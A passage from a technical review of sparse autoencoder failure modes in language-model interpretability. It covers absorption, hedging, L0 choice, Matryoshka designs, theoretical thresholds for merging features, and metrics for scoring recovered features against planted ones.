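Absorption requires latents whose encoder and decoder point in different directions. One remedy is to tie the weights so that each latent's encoder and decoder share a direction. Early work on sparse autoencoders did this, but it became less common after Bricken and colleagues stopped doing it in 2023.

*Broken Latents*, a follow-up to *A is for Absorption*, reports that a tied autoencoder recovers all the planted features in the nested four-feature model. A tied latent along p has an activation of 1 whenever the parent is present, with or without the child. To stay inactive when both are present, it would have to turn towards p − c, and it would then reconstruct the wrong direction when the parent appeared alone. An absorbed child latent along p + c would also cause errors, because it would fire at 0.71 whenever the parent appeared alone. Tied latents interfere with one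 another unless they are perpendicular, and *Broken Latents* suggests that this is why they resist absorption.

Tied weights also helped when there were more latents than features. *Broken Latents* describes an experiment with four independent features, each firing on 20% of inputs, and eight latents. The ordinary autoencoder left two latents unused, learned one feature twice, and used another latent for the combination of features 0 and 1. When that latent fired, the separate latents for the two features didn't. So an autoencoder with extra latents can merge features even when they aren't nested. The tied autoencoder learned four clean latents and left the other four unused. With the same surplus of latents, it also recovered the features when features 1 and 2 were children of feature 0.

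These results may depend on how often the child occurs with its parent. Two tied latents along p + c and p − c also reconstruct a nested pair exactly, much like the diagonal latents in the compass example. Their L1 is 1.41 on every input that contains the parent, while the clean latents have an L1 of 1 when the child is absent and 2 when it is present. The clean pair therefore has the lower average L1 only if the child is present on less than about 41% of the parent's inputs. In the four-feature model, it is present on 20% of them. Above 41%, the diagonal pair has the lower penalty, although the clean solution remains a local minimum and training could still converge to it.

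On Gemma 2 2B, a real language model, tied autoencoders still had problems resembling absorption. Tied weights also fail in toy models when the autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features, which may well be the case for language models.

### The mismatch between encoder and decoder

In the clean solution to the four-feature model, each latent's encoder and decoder are parallel. With full absorption, the parent latent's encoder points along p − c and its decoder along p, while the child latent's encoder points along c and its decoder along p + c. In both latents, the encoder and decoder are 45 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.71.

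Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch could help detect absorption, and that researchers might use absorption to recover hierarchies between features. The idea is attractive because anyone can compute the mismatch from an autoencoder's weights, without labelled data or ground truth. But they caution that a mismatch may have other causes.

Mismatch between encoder and decoder is normal in autoencoders trained on language models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured their similarity in publicly available autoencoders. The average was about 0.8 for Gemma-2-9B and about 0.55 in its early layers, and it was lower still for Llama-3.1-8B. A threshold of 0.71 would therefore flag a large share of latents.

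Zhang and Wang argue that most of this mismatch is harmless. Activations in a language model cluster around a common average direction. An encoder that pointed anywhere near that direction would fire on almost every input, so it has to be nearly perpendicular to the average to fire rarely. The decoder doesn't have this constraint. Superposition also adds some mismatch. If two planted directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, an encoder that responds to one and ignores the other must point about 17 degrees away from the direction it detects.

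A detector that instead looks for pairs of latents with similar decoders and different encoders could confuse absorption with another fault, which Zhang and Wang call sharding. In sharding, several latents write nearly the same direction in different contexts. For example, in an autoencoder trained on the small model Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoders have a similarity of 0.74, but their encoders only 0.21. In a sample, the latents fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Adding either decoder direction to the model's activations had very similar effects on the output.

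To tell the two faults apart, Zhang and Wang look at where the latents fire. Sharded latents fire in largely separate places, whereas in absorption one latent's firings may lie largely within the other's. This test works for some cases of partial absorption, but the fully absorbed pair in the four-feature model would look sharded because those latents never fire together. Identifying absorption there requires knowing that the parent feature was present when its latent didn't fire, which the autoencoder's weights and activations alone don't show.

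A latent whose encoder and decoder closely match isn't necessarily clean either. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) started each latent with identical encoder and decoder directions, and the latents that still matched almost exactly after training were nearly all dead, meaning they never fired. *Broken Latents* trained an autoencoder with only one latent on a parent, two children and an unrelated feature. That latent worked, but it blended the parent with both children even though its encoder and decoder were nearly identical.

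## How too few latents blend correlated features

The one-latent autoencoder in *Broken Latents* had no latents for the two child features, and it added part of each to the parent's latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this error "hedging" in *Feature Hedging*.

### One latent and two features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso planted two features as perpendicular directions of length one in a 50-dimensional space, then trained an autoencoder with a single latent. Both features fire at strength 1, and the first fires on 25% of inputs. A clean latent would represent the first feature and ignore the second. The researchers varied only how often the second feature fires with and without the first.

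| Relation | Second feature's rate when the first fires | Its rate when the first does not | What the latent learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first feature only |
| Nested | 20% | 0% | The first feature plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | The first plus some of the second, if the L1 penalty is low |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second |

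Even in the independent case, the trained decoder bias, which the autoencoder adds to every output, included the second feature's direction at a strength of 0.2. That amount is wrong on every input, but it lowers the average squared error. Leaving the feature out gives a squared error of 1 on the fifth of inputs that contain it, or 0.20 on average. Always adding 0.2 of it gives an average of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

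The bias also helps explain the signs in the other rows. It supplies a fixed amount of the second feature, and the latent can correct that amount when the first feature fires. If the latent fires exactly when the first feature does, the best correction is the difference between the two rates in the table. This difference is zero for independent features, positive for the nested and positively correlated pairs, and negative for the anti-correlated pair.

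A stronger L1 penalty helped only with positively correlated features, where the latent was a blend at a penalty weight of 0.001 and clean at 0.1. In that case, the second feature sometimes appears alone, and a latent that leans towards it also fires on those inputs, which increases the penalty. Leaning towards a nested child doesn't make the latent fire more often, because the child never appears alone. Leaning away from an anti-correlated feature doesn't make it fire more often either.

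With two latents and the same low penalty, the autoencoder recovered both the positively correlated and the anti-correlated pair perfectly, so correlation alone was not enough to cause the error. Adding a second latent doesn't fix the nested pair, which would then show absorption.

### Why the blend has the lowest error

The nested case is simple enough to solve by hand. Take a tied latent of length one with no biases, so that only its direction can change, and let it point at an angle t from the parent towards the child. The parent fires alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%. The latent reconstructs the part of each input that lies along its own direction, and the rest is error. The squared error is sin²t when the parent is alone and 1 − sin 2t when both are present, so the average is

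0.3 sin²t + 0.1(1 − sin 2t).

A clean latent, at t = 0, has an average error of 0.10 because it misses the child entirely on a tenth of inputs. A slight tilt adds very little error when the parent is alone, since sin²t grows with the square of the angle, but it reduces the error when both are present in proportion to the angle. The average error is lowest when tan 2t = 2/3, where t is about 17 degrees and the error is about 0.07.

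More generally, if the parent fires alone with probability p and with its child with probability q, the best angle t satisfies tan 2t = 2q/p. This angle is zero only if the child never fires. For the nested pair in the table, p is 0.20 and q is 0.05, so the formula gives the child 0.24 times the parent's weight, close to the quarter that the trained autoencoder learned. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.3, the best angle is about 40 degrees, nearly an even mixture.

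An L1 penalty with a weight of 0.1 moves the 17-degree optimum by less than a fifth of a degree. The latent fires on the same 40% of inputs whether or not it tilts. No weight makes the clean parent direction the best one. Below a weight of 2, tilting the latent slightly towards the child still lowers the loss, and at 2 or above, a latent along the child alone has a lower loss than one along the clean parent.

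Hedging of this size is easy to miss even with planted features. The blended latent fires exactly when the parent does, so checking when it fires would not reveal the blending. Its cosine similarity with the parent is 0.96, above the 0.95 that Plascencia required to count a feature as recovered.

The tilt lowers the loss because the loss squares the error. If the loss were the length of the error instead, its average would be 0.3 sin t + 0.1(cos t − sin t) for angles t up to 45 degrees, and the clean direction would be best. This holds only if the parent appears alone often enough. If the two probabilities were swapped, an even blend would be best again.

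The forum version of *Feature Hedging* uses this idea in a method called snap loss, which trains on squared error first and later switches to the unsquared length of the error. Snap loss gave clean latents in all the one-latent tests with correlated features. It stopped working in a larger model when the correlated features fired on 15% of inputs instead of 10%, and it also failed for a parent feature that never appeared without one of its 14 children. It made no clear difference on language models.

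### How hedging differs from absorption

| | Absorption | Hedging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latents available | Both features have one | Only one feature has one |
| Part of the loss responsible | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | Nested, or nearly so | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Effect of more latents | Worse | Better |
| Encoder and decoder | Change in different ways | Tilt together |

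Choosing an autoencoder's width involves a trade-off, since a narrower one has less absorption but more hedging. A mismatch between the encoder and decoder might reveal absorption, but it does not reveal hedging, because in hedging the two tilt together.

*HiPACE* nevertheless uses this mismatch as a hedging score. It examined the main latent for each of 50 families of related words in an autoencoder trained on Pythia-160M. The median similarity between encoder and decoder was 0.94, so *HiPACE* concluded that hedging did not cause an unexpected result in its data. But the hedged latent in the nested experiment also has a closely matching encoder and decoder, so high similarity can't rule out hedging.

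For the same reason, tying the weights does little to prevent this blending. In the one-latent test in *Broken Latents*, where the parent fired on 30% of inputs and each child on 40% of those, tied and untied autoencoders learned almost the same blend.

*Broken Latents* also gave a tied autoencoder five latents for 20 perpendicular features. The features' strengths fell from 20 to 1 along the list while their firing rates rose to 30%. The autoencoder should keep the five features that would cause the most squared error if left out, which were features 4 to 8. When all the features fired independently, it recovered those five.

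The researchers then made feature 12 the parent of features 5 and 7. Feature 12 was too weak to get its own latent, so the latents for 5 and 7 each took in part of it. Each also took in a negative part of the other child feature, probably because the output would otherwise contain too much of feature 12 when both fired. Hedging can therefore mix a parent feature into its children's latents, as well as a child feature into its parent's latent.

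When feature 6 was the parent instead, the autoencoder mixed features 5, 6 and 7 in two latents and used the spare latent for feature 3. Leaving out feature 6 would have caused the most error, so even the most important feature isn't guaranteed its own latent.

In the feature 12 experiment, the blended latents fired at several distinct strengths. The latent for feature 7 fired strongly when feature 7 was present and weakly when feature 12 appeared without it. The researchers added a penalty that pushed each latent to be perpendicular to the inputs on which it fired weakly. The penalty restored clean latents for features 4 to 8. When feature 6 was the parent, it produced five clean latents but none for feature 6. The researchers had not got the method to work well on a language model, and they suspected that the different strengths overlap too much there to separate.

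### Hedging degree

If hedging has mixed part of a feature into another feature's latent, that latent should lose the part once the first feature gets its own latent. Chanin and colleagues looked for this change to detect hedging in language models. In the 17-degree example, adding a clean latent for the child would let the parent's decoder move back by 0.29 along the child's direction.

To measure this, the researchers take a trained autoencoder, add N new latents and continue training. They also continue training an unextended copy on the same data. For each old latent i, δᵢ is the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions. The hedging degree is

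h = average over i of (‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_rand δᵢ‖).

P_new keeps only the part of δᵢ that lies in the space spanned by the new latents. P_rand does the same for N random directions, which removes the overlap expected by chance. The measure uses the decoder because when absorption gives a child its own latent, it changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder.

Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to autoencoders of different widths trained on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Hedging degree was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below than in wider autoencoders, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width they tried. The number of active latents and the layer mattered much less than width. Batch top-k autoencoders had a higher hedging degree than those with an L1 penalty, possibly because L1 can remove hedging between positively correlated features. Hedging degree also rises with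 the number of added latents, up to about 250, so it is only useful for comparing autoencoders extended by the same amount.

The forum version reports an earlier test in which an autoencoder grew from 64 latents to 512 in steps of 64. At each step, about 40 to 50% of the change in the old latents lay in the space of the new ones, compared with about 2% for a random space of the same size.

In another test, the researchers added one latent to an autoencoder with 8,192 latents, and it responded to stylesheet links in HTML. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. It looks as if the old latent had mixed a parent feature with part of its child, and lost that part once the child had its own latent. This remains an interpretation because no features were planted. A positive hedging degree is consistent with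 hedging but doesn't show what the true features were.

### The Matryoshka trade-off

A Matryoshka SAE tries to prevent absorption by making its first latents reconstruct the input on their own. It has several nested sizes, and its loss adds up the losses at all of them:

L = Σₘ (‖a − âₘ‖² + λSₘ)

Here âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and Sₘ is their sparsity penalty. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the main language-model version used m values of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The early latents tend to learn general features because they have to reduce the error across all inputs with few directions.

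For example, in the four-feature absorption model, the parent fires alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%. Suppose the inner level contains only the parent's latent and the child's latent comes later. The table gives the inner level's average squared error, ignoring the other two features.

| Parent latent | Inner error |
| --- | --- |
| Absorbed: silent when the child fires | 0.100 |
| Clean | 0.050 |
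| Hedged: tilted 13 degrees towards the child | 0.038 |

Absorption lowered the loss in the original model, but here it would raise the inner error by 0.05, because the inner level doesn't have the child's latent to supply the missing parent feature. However, the inner level is itself a very narrow autoencoder, and its error is lowest when the parent's latent is hedged.

The full autoencoder also has a latent for the child, so its part of the loss pulls the parent's latent back towards the clean direction. It can't remove the blend completely, because near the clean direction a slight tilt adds almost nothing to the full reconstruction error but still reduces the inner error.

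*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* found that its autoencoder recovered a planted tree of 20 features, with only small overlaps between latents and the wrong features. The forum version of *Feature Hedging* trained a Matryoshka SAE on the same toy model, with nested sizes of 3, 12 and 20. Each of the three innermost latents learned a parent mixed with its children, so the small overlaps in the first experiment may well have been hedging too. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active latents per token, the nested design explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for an ordinary batch top-k autoencoder.

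Absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder and hedging adds it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two effects cancel by multiplying the loss at each inner level by a weight β. Setting β to zero gives an ordinary autoencoder, while a very large β makes the inner latents minimise only their own error.

One test used a parent feature with three children, each firing on 15% of the parent's inputs, and started training from the correct solution. With β = 0, the autoencoder moved to absorption. When only the inner loss shaped the parent's latent, the autoencoder moved to hedging. With β = 0.25, it kept the correct solution almost perfectly.

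The children in that test all fired equally often. When the researchers changed their firing rates to 2%, 20% and 50%, no single weight suited all three. At the best value they found, 0.17, the parent's latent slightly absorbed the rarest child and slightly hedged the most common one. Firing rates vary much more in language models, so one weight per level can only be a compromise. Still, on Gemma-2-2B, setting each level's weight to about 0.75 times that of the next larger level improved several benchmark scores over both the ordinary design and the standard Matryoshka design.

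### Setting L0 too low or too high

An autoencoder can have a latent for every feature and still blend them if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five perpendicular features that each fired on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which were otherwise unrelated. A batch top-k autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features.

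The researchers then lowered the L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution. Training moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took in part of feature 0. When the correlation was −0.4, these latents took in a negative component of feature 0, and when there was no correlation, they stayed clean.

The reason is much the same as in the 17-degree example. Suppose an input contains two features at strengths m₁ and m₂, but only the first feature's latent may fire. Tilting that latent by a small amount ε towards the second feature reduces the squared error by about 2εm₁m₂. On inputs where the tilt increases the error, the increase grows only with ε². Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum when some inputs contain more features than the autoencoder may use.

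The proof assumes tied weights and no biases, and it predicts that even independent features will blend if they sometimes occur together. But the trained autoencoders did not blend uncorrelated features, perhaps because their biases supplied the average of the missing features, as the bias did in the one-latent experiment.

A larger test used 50 features with a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, yet the mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and here such a plot would make the wrong dictionary look better.

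With an L0 of 18, the autoencoder also learned some mixed latents, but many were correct. The forum post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* found that in a similar model, the mixtures at high L0 did not follow the correlations between features. It suggests that the extra active latents allow several ways to reconstruct the data perfectly, and that training settles on one of the wrong ones.

Errors from a low L0 are also harder to undo than errors from a high one. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, the autoencoder recovered the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong.

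One proposed way to find the right L0 without ground truth is to average the absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike and the average rises. In the 50-feature model, the average was lowest at the true L0.

For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this method pointed to an L0 of about 200 to 250. Classifiers limited to a few latents also performed best in about that range. Most of the publicly available autoencoders surveyed had an L0 below 100, which suggests that many blend features. The estimate is rough because in some layers the average hardly changes over a wide range of L0.

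The right L0 also depends on the autoencoder's width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data. The cleanest results came at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent ones. Even then, the latents contained parts of the 25 features that had no latent of their own.

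## When a merged feature is the cheapest solution

In those toy models, the autoencoder merged features because absorption and hedging both lower the loss. Several recent papers try to work out when this happens in general. Most predict merging whenever active latents are limited or penalized, but one argues that it should disappear in large enough autoencoders.

### A price threshold for collapse into the parent

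*HiPACE* calculates when a single latent is a cheaper way to represent a family of related features than one latent per feature. Take a parent concept such as fruit, with children such as apple, banana and pear. In the planted data, each child's direction is v + ar. All the children share the parent direction v, each has its own residual direction r, and a sets the size of the residual. These directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Each child is present or absent at random, always at strength 1, so an input with k children present is

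x = kv + a(r₁ + … + rₖ).

The loss is the squared error plus a price λ for every active latent.

| Solution | Active latents | Squared error | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One latent per child | k | 0 | λk |
| One latent for the parent direction | 1 | a²k | λ + a²k |

The parent latent costs no more than the child latents when λ(k − 1) ≥ a²k, which gives the threshold

λ ≥ a²k/(k − 1).

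If a² is 0.25, the parent latent gives a lower loss than the child latents when the penalty per active latent is above 0.50 with two children present, or above 0.33 with four. At a penalty of 0.40, the child latents give the lower loss for two children (0.80 against 0.90), but the parent latent does for four (1.40 against 1.60). With only one child present, the parent latent always gives the higher loss, because either option uses one latent and the parent latent still misses the residual.

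*HiPACE* calls this collapse into the parent "absorption", but it is nearly the reverse of the absorption in the nested toy model, where the parent latent did not fire when the child was present and the reconstruction stayed perfect. Here, the parent latent fires on every member of the family, and the output no longer shows which child was present.

The difference matters for Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption in the original sense. If the innermost level already contains the parent direction, each residual latent reduces the error by a² and adds a penalty of λ, so the threshold drops to a². With four children and a² = 0.25, the residual latents disappear at λ = 0.25 instead of 0.33. The same design could therefore keep parent latents from failing to fire but also make collapse into the parent easier.

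### How well the threshold predicts

*HiPACE* checked the formula on 30 combinations of family size and a². For each one, it generated 20,000 inputs, computed the cost of both solutions on every input, and found the price at which the parent latent had the lower cost on at least half of the inputs with two or more children present. All 30 results were within 5.3% of the prediction. This is a weak test, since it uses the same two cost formulas as the prediction and involves no training. It mainly confirms that the most common number of children, which the prediction uses, is close to the median.

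In a harder test, *HiPACE* trained top-k autoencoders on 16 combinations. In 12 of them, the switch between the two solutions came within one latent of the predicted budget. The other four all involved families of 16 children, and their autoencoders kept a parent latent alongside latents for individual residuals.

Such a mixed solution never has the lowest loss when each active latent adds a penalty of λ. Adding a residual latent to the parent latent lowers the loss only if λ is below a², and in that case using the child latents lowers it further. But a top-k autoencoder has a fixed limit on active latents and gains nothing by using fewer. Suppose four children are present, a² is 0.25 and the limit is two latents. The parent latent alone leaves an error of 1.00, the best combination of two child latents leaves 0.94, and the parent latent plus one residual latent leaves 0.75. Large families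 often exceed the limit in this way. For example, with 16 children that are each present 30% of the time, the average input contains 4.8 children.

In a language model, the true directions and the value of a are unknown, so *HiPACE* tested the looser prediction that families with a higher estimated threshold should collapse less. It used noun families from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and public top-k autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M.

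The researchers preregistered the measure and pass mark for one test. For each of 50 families, they fed in the child words one at a time and recorded the share for which the same latent was the most active. To pass, this share needed a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the estimated threshold, but the correlation was +0.41. Repeats with other layers, other estimates of the parent direction and the larger Pythia-410M also failed.

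Family size accounts for much of this result. One latent must come top at least a quarter of the time in a family of four words, but this baseline falls to a tenth in a family of ten. Small families also tend to have higher estimated thresholds. When the researchers subtracted the baseline, the correlations fell to nearly zero. The test also matched the theory poorly, because a single word contains one child and the formula needs at least two.

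*HiPACE* then used the same 50 families to develop another measure, which compares how well the autoencoder's decoder directions match the parent direction and the child directions. After controlling for family size, the difference between the two matches had a correlation of −0.68 with the threshold in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11. The researchers then applied the measure unchanged to new families, 75 in layer 6 and 41 in layer 11, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. They also replaced the true children with children from other families 500 times, and no replacement gave a correlation as strong.

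So the pattern seems specific to real families, but it is much less clear that a price threshold causes it. For a given family size, the estimated threshold varies only with a², and the researchers estimated both a² and the gap from the same activations. They also chose a different version of the measure for each layer.

An intervention in layer 6 was also inconclusive. Adding the parent direction to the model's activations raised the correct parent category's score, subtracting it lowered the score, and random directions had almost no effect. But adding a child direction had the same median effect as adding the parent direction, so the experiment did not isolate a parent feature.

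### The rate-distortion-polysemanticity trade-off

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, look beyond single families. They call the average number of active latents the rate and the average squared error the distortion. The third quantity, polysemanticity, measures how far the latents are from single planted directions:

P = average over latents of (1 − c²)

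Here c is the latent's cosine similarity with the planted direction it matches best. A clean latent scores 0, the north-east latent from the compass example scores 0.5, and the 17-degree blend from the hedging example scores 0.08.

Their general theorem states that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never improve the best achievable rate or distortion, though it may leave them unchanged. This is true almost by definition, because a stricter limit leaves fewer autoencoders to choose from.

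To work out the size of the cost, Mencattini and colleagues assume that concepts are perpendicular and always have strength 1, that each latent writes whole concepts, and that there are no biases. If the latents are clean and fire only when their concept is present, each concept in an input adds one to either the rate or the distortion. Therefore

rate + distortion = average number of concepts per input.

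A merged latent can beat this total because it reconstructs two concepts while adding only one to the rate.

For example, suppose there are three concepts, A, B and C, but only two latents. The best clean solution leaves out the rarest concept, say A. The alternative is to give C its own latent and merge A with B. Merging has the lower error when

P(A and B) > P(B without A),

or in other words, when A accompanies B more than half the time. If A fires on 25% of inputs, B on 30% and both on 20%, the clean solution has an error of 0.25 and the merged one has an error of 0.15.

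Mencattini and colleagues conclude that concepts merge because they often occur together, not because they are correlated. Three independent concepts that each fire on 60% of inputs would meet the condition above. This seems to contradict the hedging experiments, in which a single latent ignored an independent second feature. The results probably differ because the decoder bias supplied the second feature's average in the hedging experiments. Without a bias, the best amount of A to add whenever B fires is the fraction of B's firings in which A also fires. Rounding that fraction to 0 or 1 gives the more-than-half rule.

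The researchers also trained top-k autoencoders on 20 planted concepts in six dimensions, with varying penalties on polysemanticity. The trade-offs went in the predicted direction, which supports the general trade-off. The experiment does not test the exact formulas, because 20 directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions.

Nobody can compute P for language models, so Mencattini and colleagues checked nine scores from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, on autoencoders trained on Gemma. They reasoned that a score that tracks polysemanticity should improve as the limits on rate and distortion loosen. None of the nine clearly did. The score in which a language model judges the latents got worse in 89% of comparisons between top-k autoencoders, and the absorption score got worse in 48%, about what chance would give.

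I don't think this is strong evidence against the scores. The theorem is about the best possible autoencoder within each limit. An ordinary autoencoder with looser limits can easily be more polysemantic than one with tighter limits, so a valid score could fail the check.

### Merged solutions that are not the cheapest

Training can also end in a merged solution even when a better one exists. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, one pointing east and one pointing north, that each appear alone at strength 1. There are two latents, and only one may fire at a time. In the merged solution, the first latent fires equally on both features and outputs half of each whenever it fires, while the second never fires. The squared error is 0.5 for each feature, or 1 in total, whereas two clean latents would have no error. Training can't improve the first latent, because no single latent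 can bring the total below 1, and the second gets no training signal because it never fires.

Tang and colleagues prove that merged solutions of this kind are common. For every division of the features among the latents that an encoder can produce and that gives at least one latent several features, there is a partial minimum with avoidable error, which they call spurious. Real training changes the encoder and decoder together, so it may escape some of these points. Restarting silent latents during training lowered the final loss on Llama 3.1 8B, which is consistent with training otherwise getting stuck at such points but doesn't show that the latents became cleaner.

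With more latents than features, some solutions even reconstruct every feature perfectly without a single latent along a planted direction.

The researchers also built a benchmark with 1,000 planted features in 768 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 16,000 latents on it. Top-k autoencoders recovered about 85% of the features at a cosine similarity above 0.95, while ReLU autoencoders recovered none. In a technique they call feature anchoring, the researchers tied some latents to known planted directions. This raised recovery of the other features from 84.8% to 89.4% for batch top-k autoencoders, but it requires knowing some of the features in advance.

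These results do not test the theory closely. With 1,000 features, the theory's error bound applies only if each feature fires on at most one input in 1,000, but in the benchmark each fires on about one in 100.

### Do large dictionaries stop merging?

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that an autoencoder recovers more of the most common features as it grows, and that a large enough one has latents for both parent and child features. In their example, the parent feature "pet" always occurs with exactly one of two children, "cat" or "dog".

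| Latents for the family | What they write | Active per input | Does one latent fire on every pet? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A blend of pet, cat and dog | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Pet + cat, pet + dog | 1 | No |
| 3 | Pet, cat, dog | 2 | Yes |

A latent for the parent should therefore disappear at medium sizes and return at large ones. But if all three features always have strength 1, two latents reconstruct every input, and a third doesn't help. The theorem behind the prediction assumes that strengths vary freely. When they do, a latent for "pet + cat" cannot match an input with a strong pet feature and a weak cat feature, so each input needs two active latents.

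Letting the parent and child features vary in strength independently also rules out absorption. If the child is strong and the parent is weak, an absorbing child latent adds too much of the parent, and the parent latent would need a negative activation to correct it.

The theories differ in several other assumptions.

| | *HiPACE* | Mencattini and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
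| Active latents | Each has a price | Fewer than some inputs need | As many as the input has features |
| Dictionary size | One latent or one per child | Fewer latents than concepts | Room for the whole family |
| Feature strengths | Fixed | Fixed | Vary freely |
| Children present together | Two or more | Any combination | Exactly one per active family |
| Prediction | Collapse into the parent above a threshold | Merging of concepts that often occur together | Separate latents for parent and children |

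The predictions hardly conflict, because they apply to different data and different losses. Dorrell's result that nested latents are unstable also applies to a different loss, since it depends on an L1 penalty that Peng and colleagues leave out.

Their theorem also doesn't guarantee clean features, because it covers when the latents fire but not what directions they write. A child latent could write the child's direction minus some of the parent's, with the parent latent firing more strongly to compensate. And the guarantee applies only to families that are common compared with all the families that don't fit in the dictionary.

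Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on two text embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained top-k autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent autoencoders had a close match in every larger autoencoder. For word prefixes, places and species, average recovery was highest at one of the two largest sizes.

Words starting with "a" show the predicted dip on the Gemini model. For each two-letter prefix, the table gives the share of words on which the main latent for "a" fired.

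| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, the latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contained part of the "a" direction, much as in absorption. But the largest autoencoder also had 128 active latents per text, while the other two had 32. When the researchers allowed 128 at every size, the dip disappeared, so most of it seems to have been caused by too few active latents rather than by the size of the dictionary. This is some evidence against the expectation that raising the limit would do little about absorption in real models, although embedding models may differ from models that generate text.

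Peng and colleagues also planted 1,024 families, each with a parent and two children, and trained autoencoders with the correct number of active latents. Between 92% and 99% of the latents had a counterpart with a similar firing pattern in every larger autoencoder. Setting the number of active latents far too low reduced this agreement. However, feature strengths varied freely in these data and parents never appeared alone, whereas the toy models that showed full absorption had fixed strengths and parents that often appeared alone. The new simulations therefore don't show whether larger dictionaries would recover both features under those conditions.

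## Deciding whether a recovered feature is clean or composite

Peng and colleagues compared latents by when they fire, whereas Mencattini and colleagues scored them by the directions they write. The two approaches can disagree about the same latent. Researchers can check both against the true features when those features are planted, but in a language model the true features are unknown, so researchers must look for indirect signs of merging.

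### Scores for directions and firing

The usual score for directions is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. For L latents and N planted features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define it as

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) × Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

Here wⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j, dᵢ is the direction of planted feature i, and the sum runs over matched pairs. All directions have length one, so each term is an absolute cosine similarity.

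Latents and features are paired one to one, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Taking the most similar pair first can give a lower total. Suppose latent A has similarities of 0.75 and 0.65 with two features, and latent B has similarities of 0.70 and 0.10 with the same two. Pairing A with the first feature leaves B with the second, for a total of 0.75 + 0.10 = 0.85. The other pairing gives 0.65 + 0.70 = 1.35.

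Uniqueness drops the one-to-one rule and lets each latent take the planted feature closest to its direction:

Uniqueness = number of different features taken / L

It falls below 1 when several latents take the same feature.

The firing scores treat each latent as a detector for its closest feature:

- Precision = inputs where both fire / inputs where the latent fires
- Recall = inputs where both fire / inputs where the feature fires
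- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count any activation above zero as firing and average each score over the latents.

All of these scores measure agreement with the answer key, so a low score doesn't show which kind of error occurred. Suppose a and b are perpendicular planted directions. The best similarity is 0.71 whether the key lists a and b separately and the method returns a + b, or the key lists a + b as a planted composite and the method returns a and b. Telling these errors apart requires the full table of similarities between latents and planted features. One latent close to two features suggests a learned composite, while two latents each partly aligned with the same feature suggest that the method split a planted composite.

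The absolute value in the formula can also hide a failure. In the compass example, north and south have an absolute similarity of 1, so two latents pointing north, one pointing east and one pointing west would get a perfect MCC even though none of them would detect the southern feature.

### Scoring an absorbed dictionary

The four-feature dictionary in which Chanin and colleagues show absorption is small enough to score by hand. Latent 0 does not fire on the one-fifth of parent firings that include the child, and latent 1 writes the parent and child directions in equal amounts.

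| Latent | Matched feature | Cosine | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Parent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1 | Child | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Feature 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Feature 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Average** | | **0.93** | **1.00** | **0.95** | **0.97** |

A researcher who checked only directions would call the parent latent clean, and one who checked only firing would call the child latent clean.

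The child latent's direction is equally close to the parent and child features, so the same dictionary gets a different average F1 and uniqueness depending on how the tie is broken. If the latent is matched to the child feature, uniqueness is 1 and the average F1 is 0.97. If it is matched to the parent feature, uniqueness is 0.75 and the average F1 is 0.81, because the child latent's recall drops to 0.20 and its F1 to 0.33.

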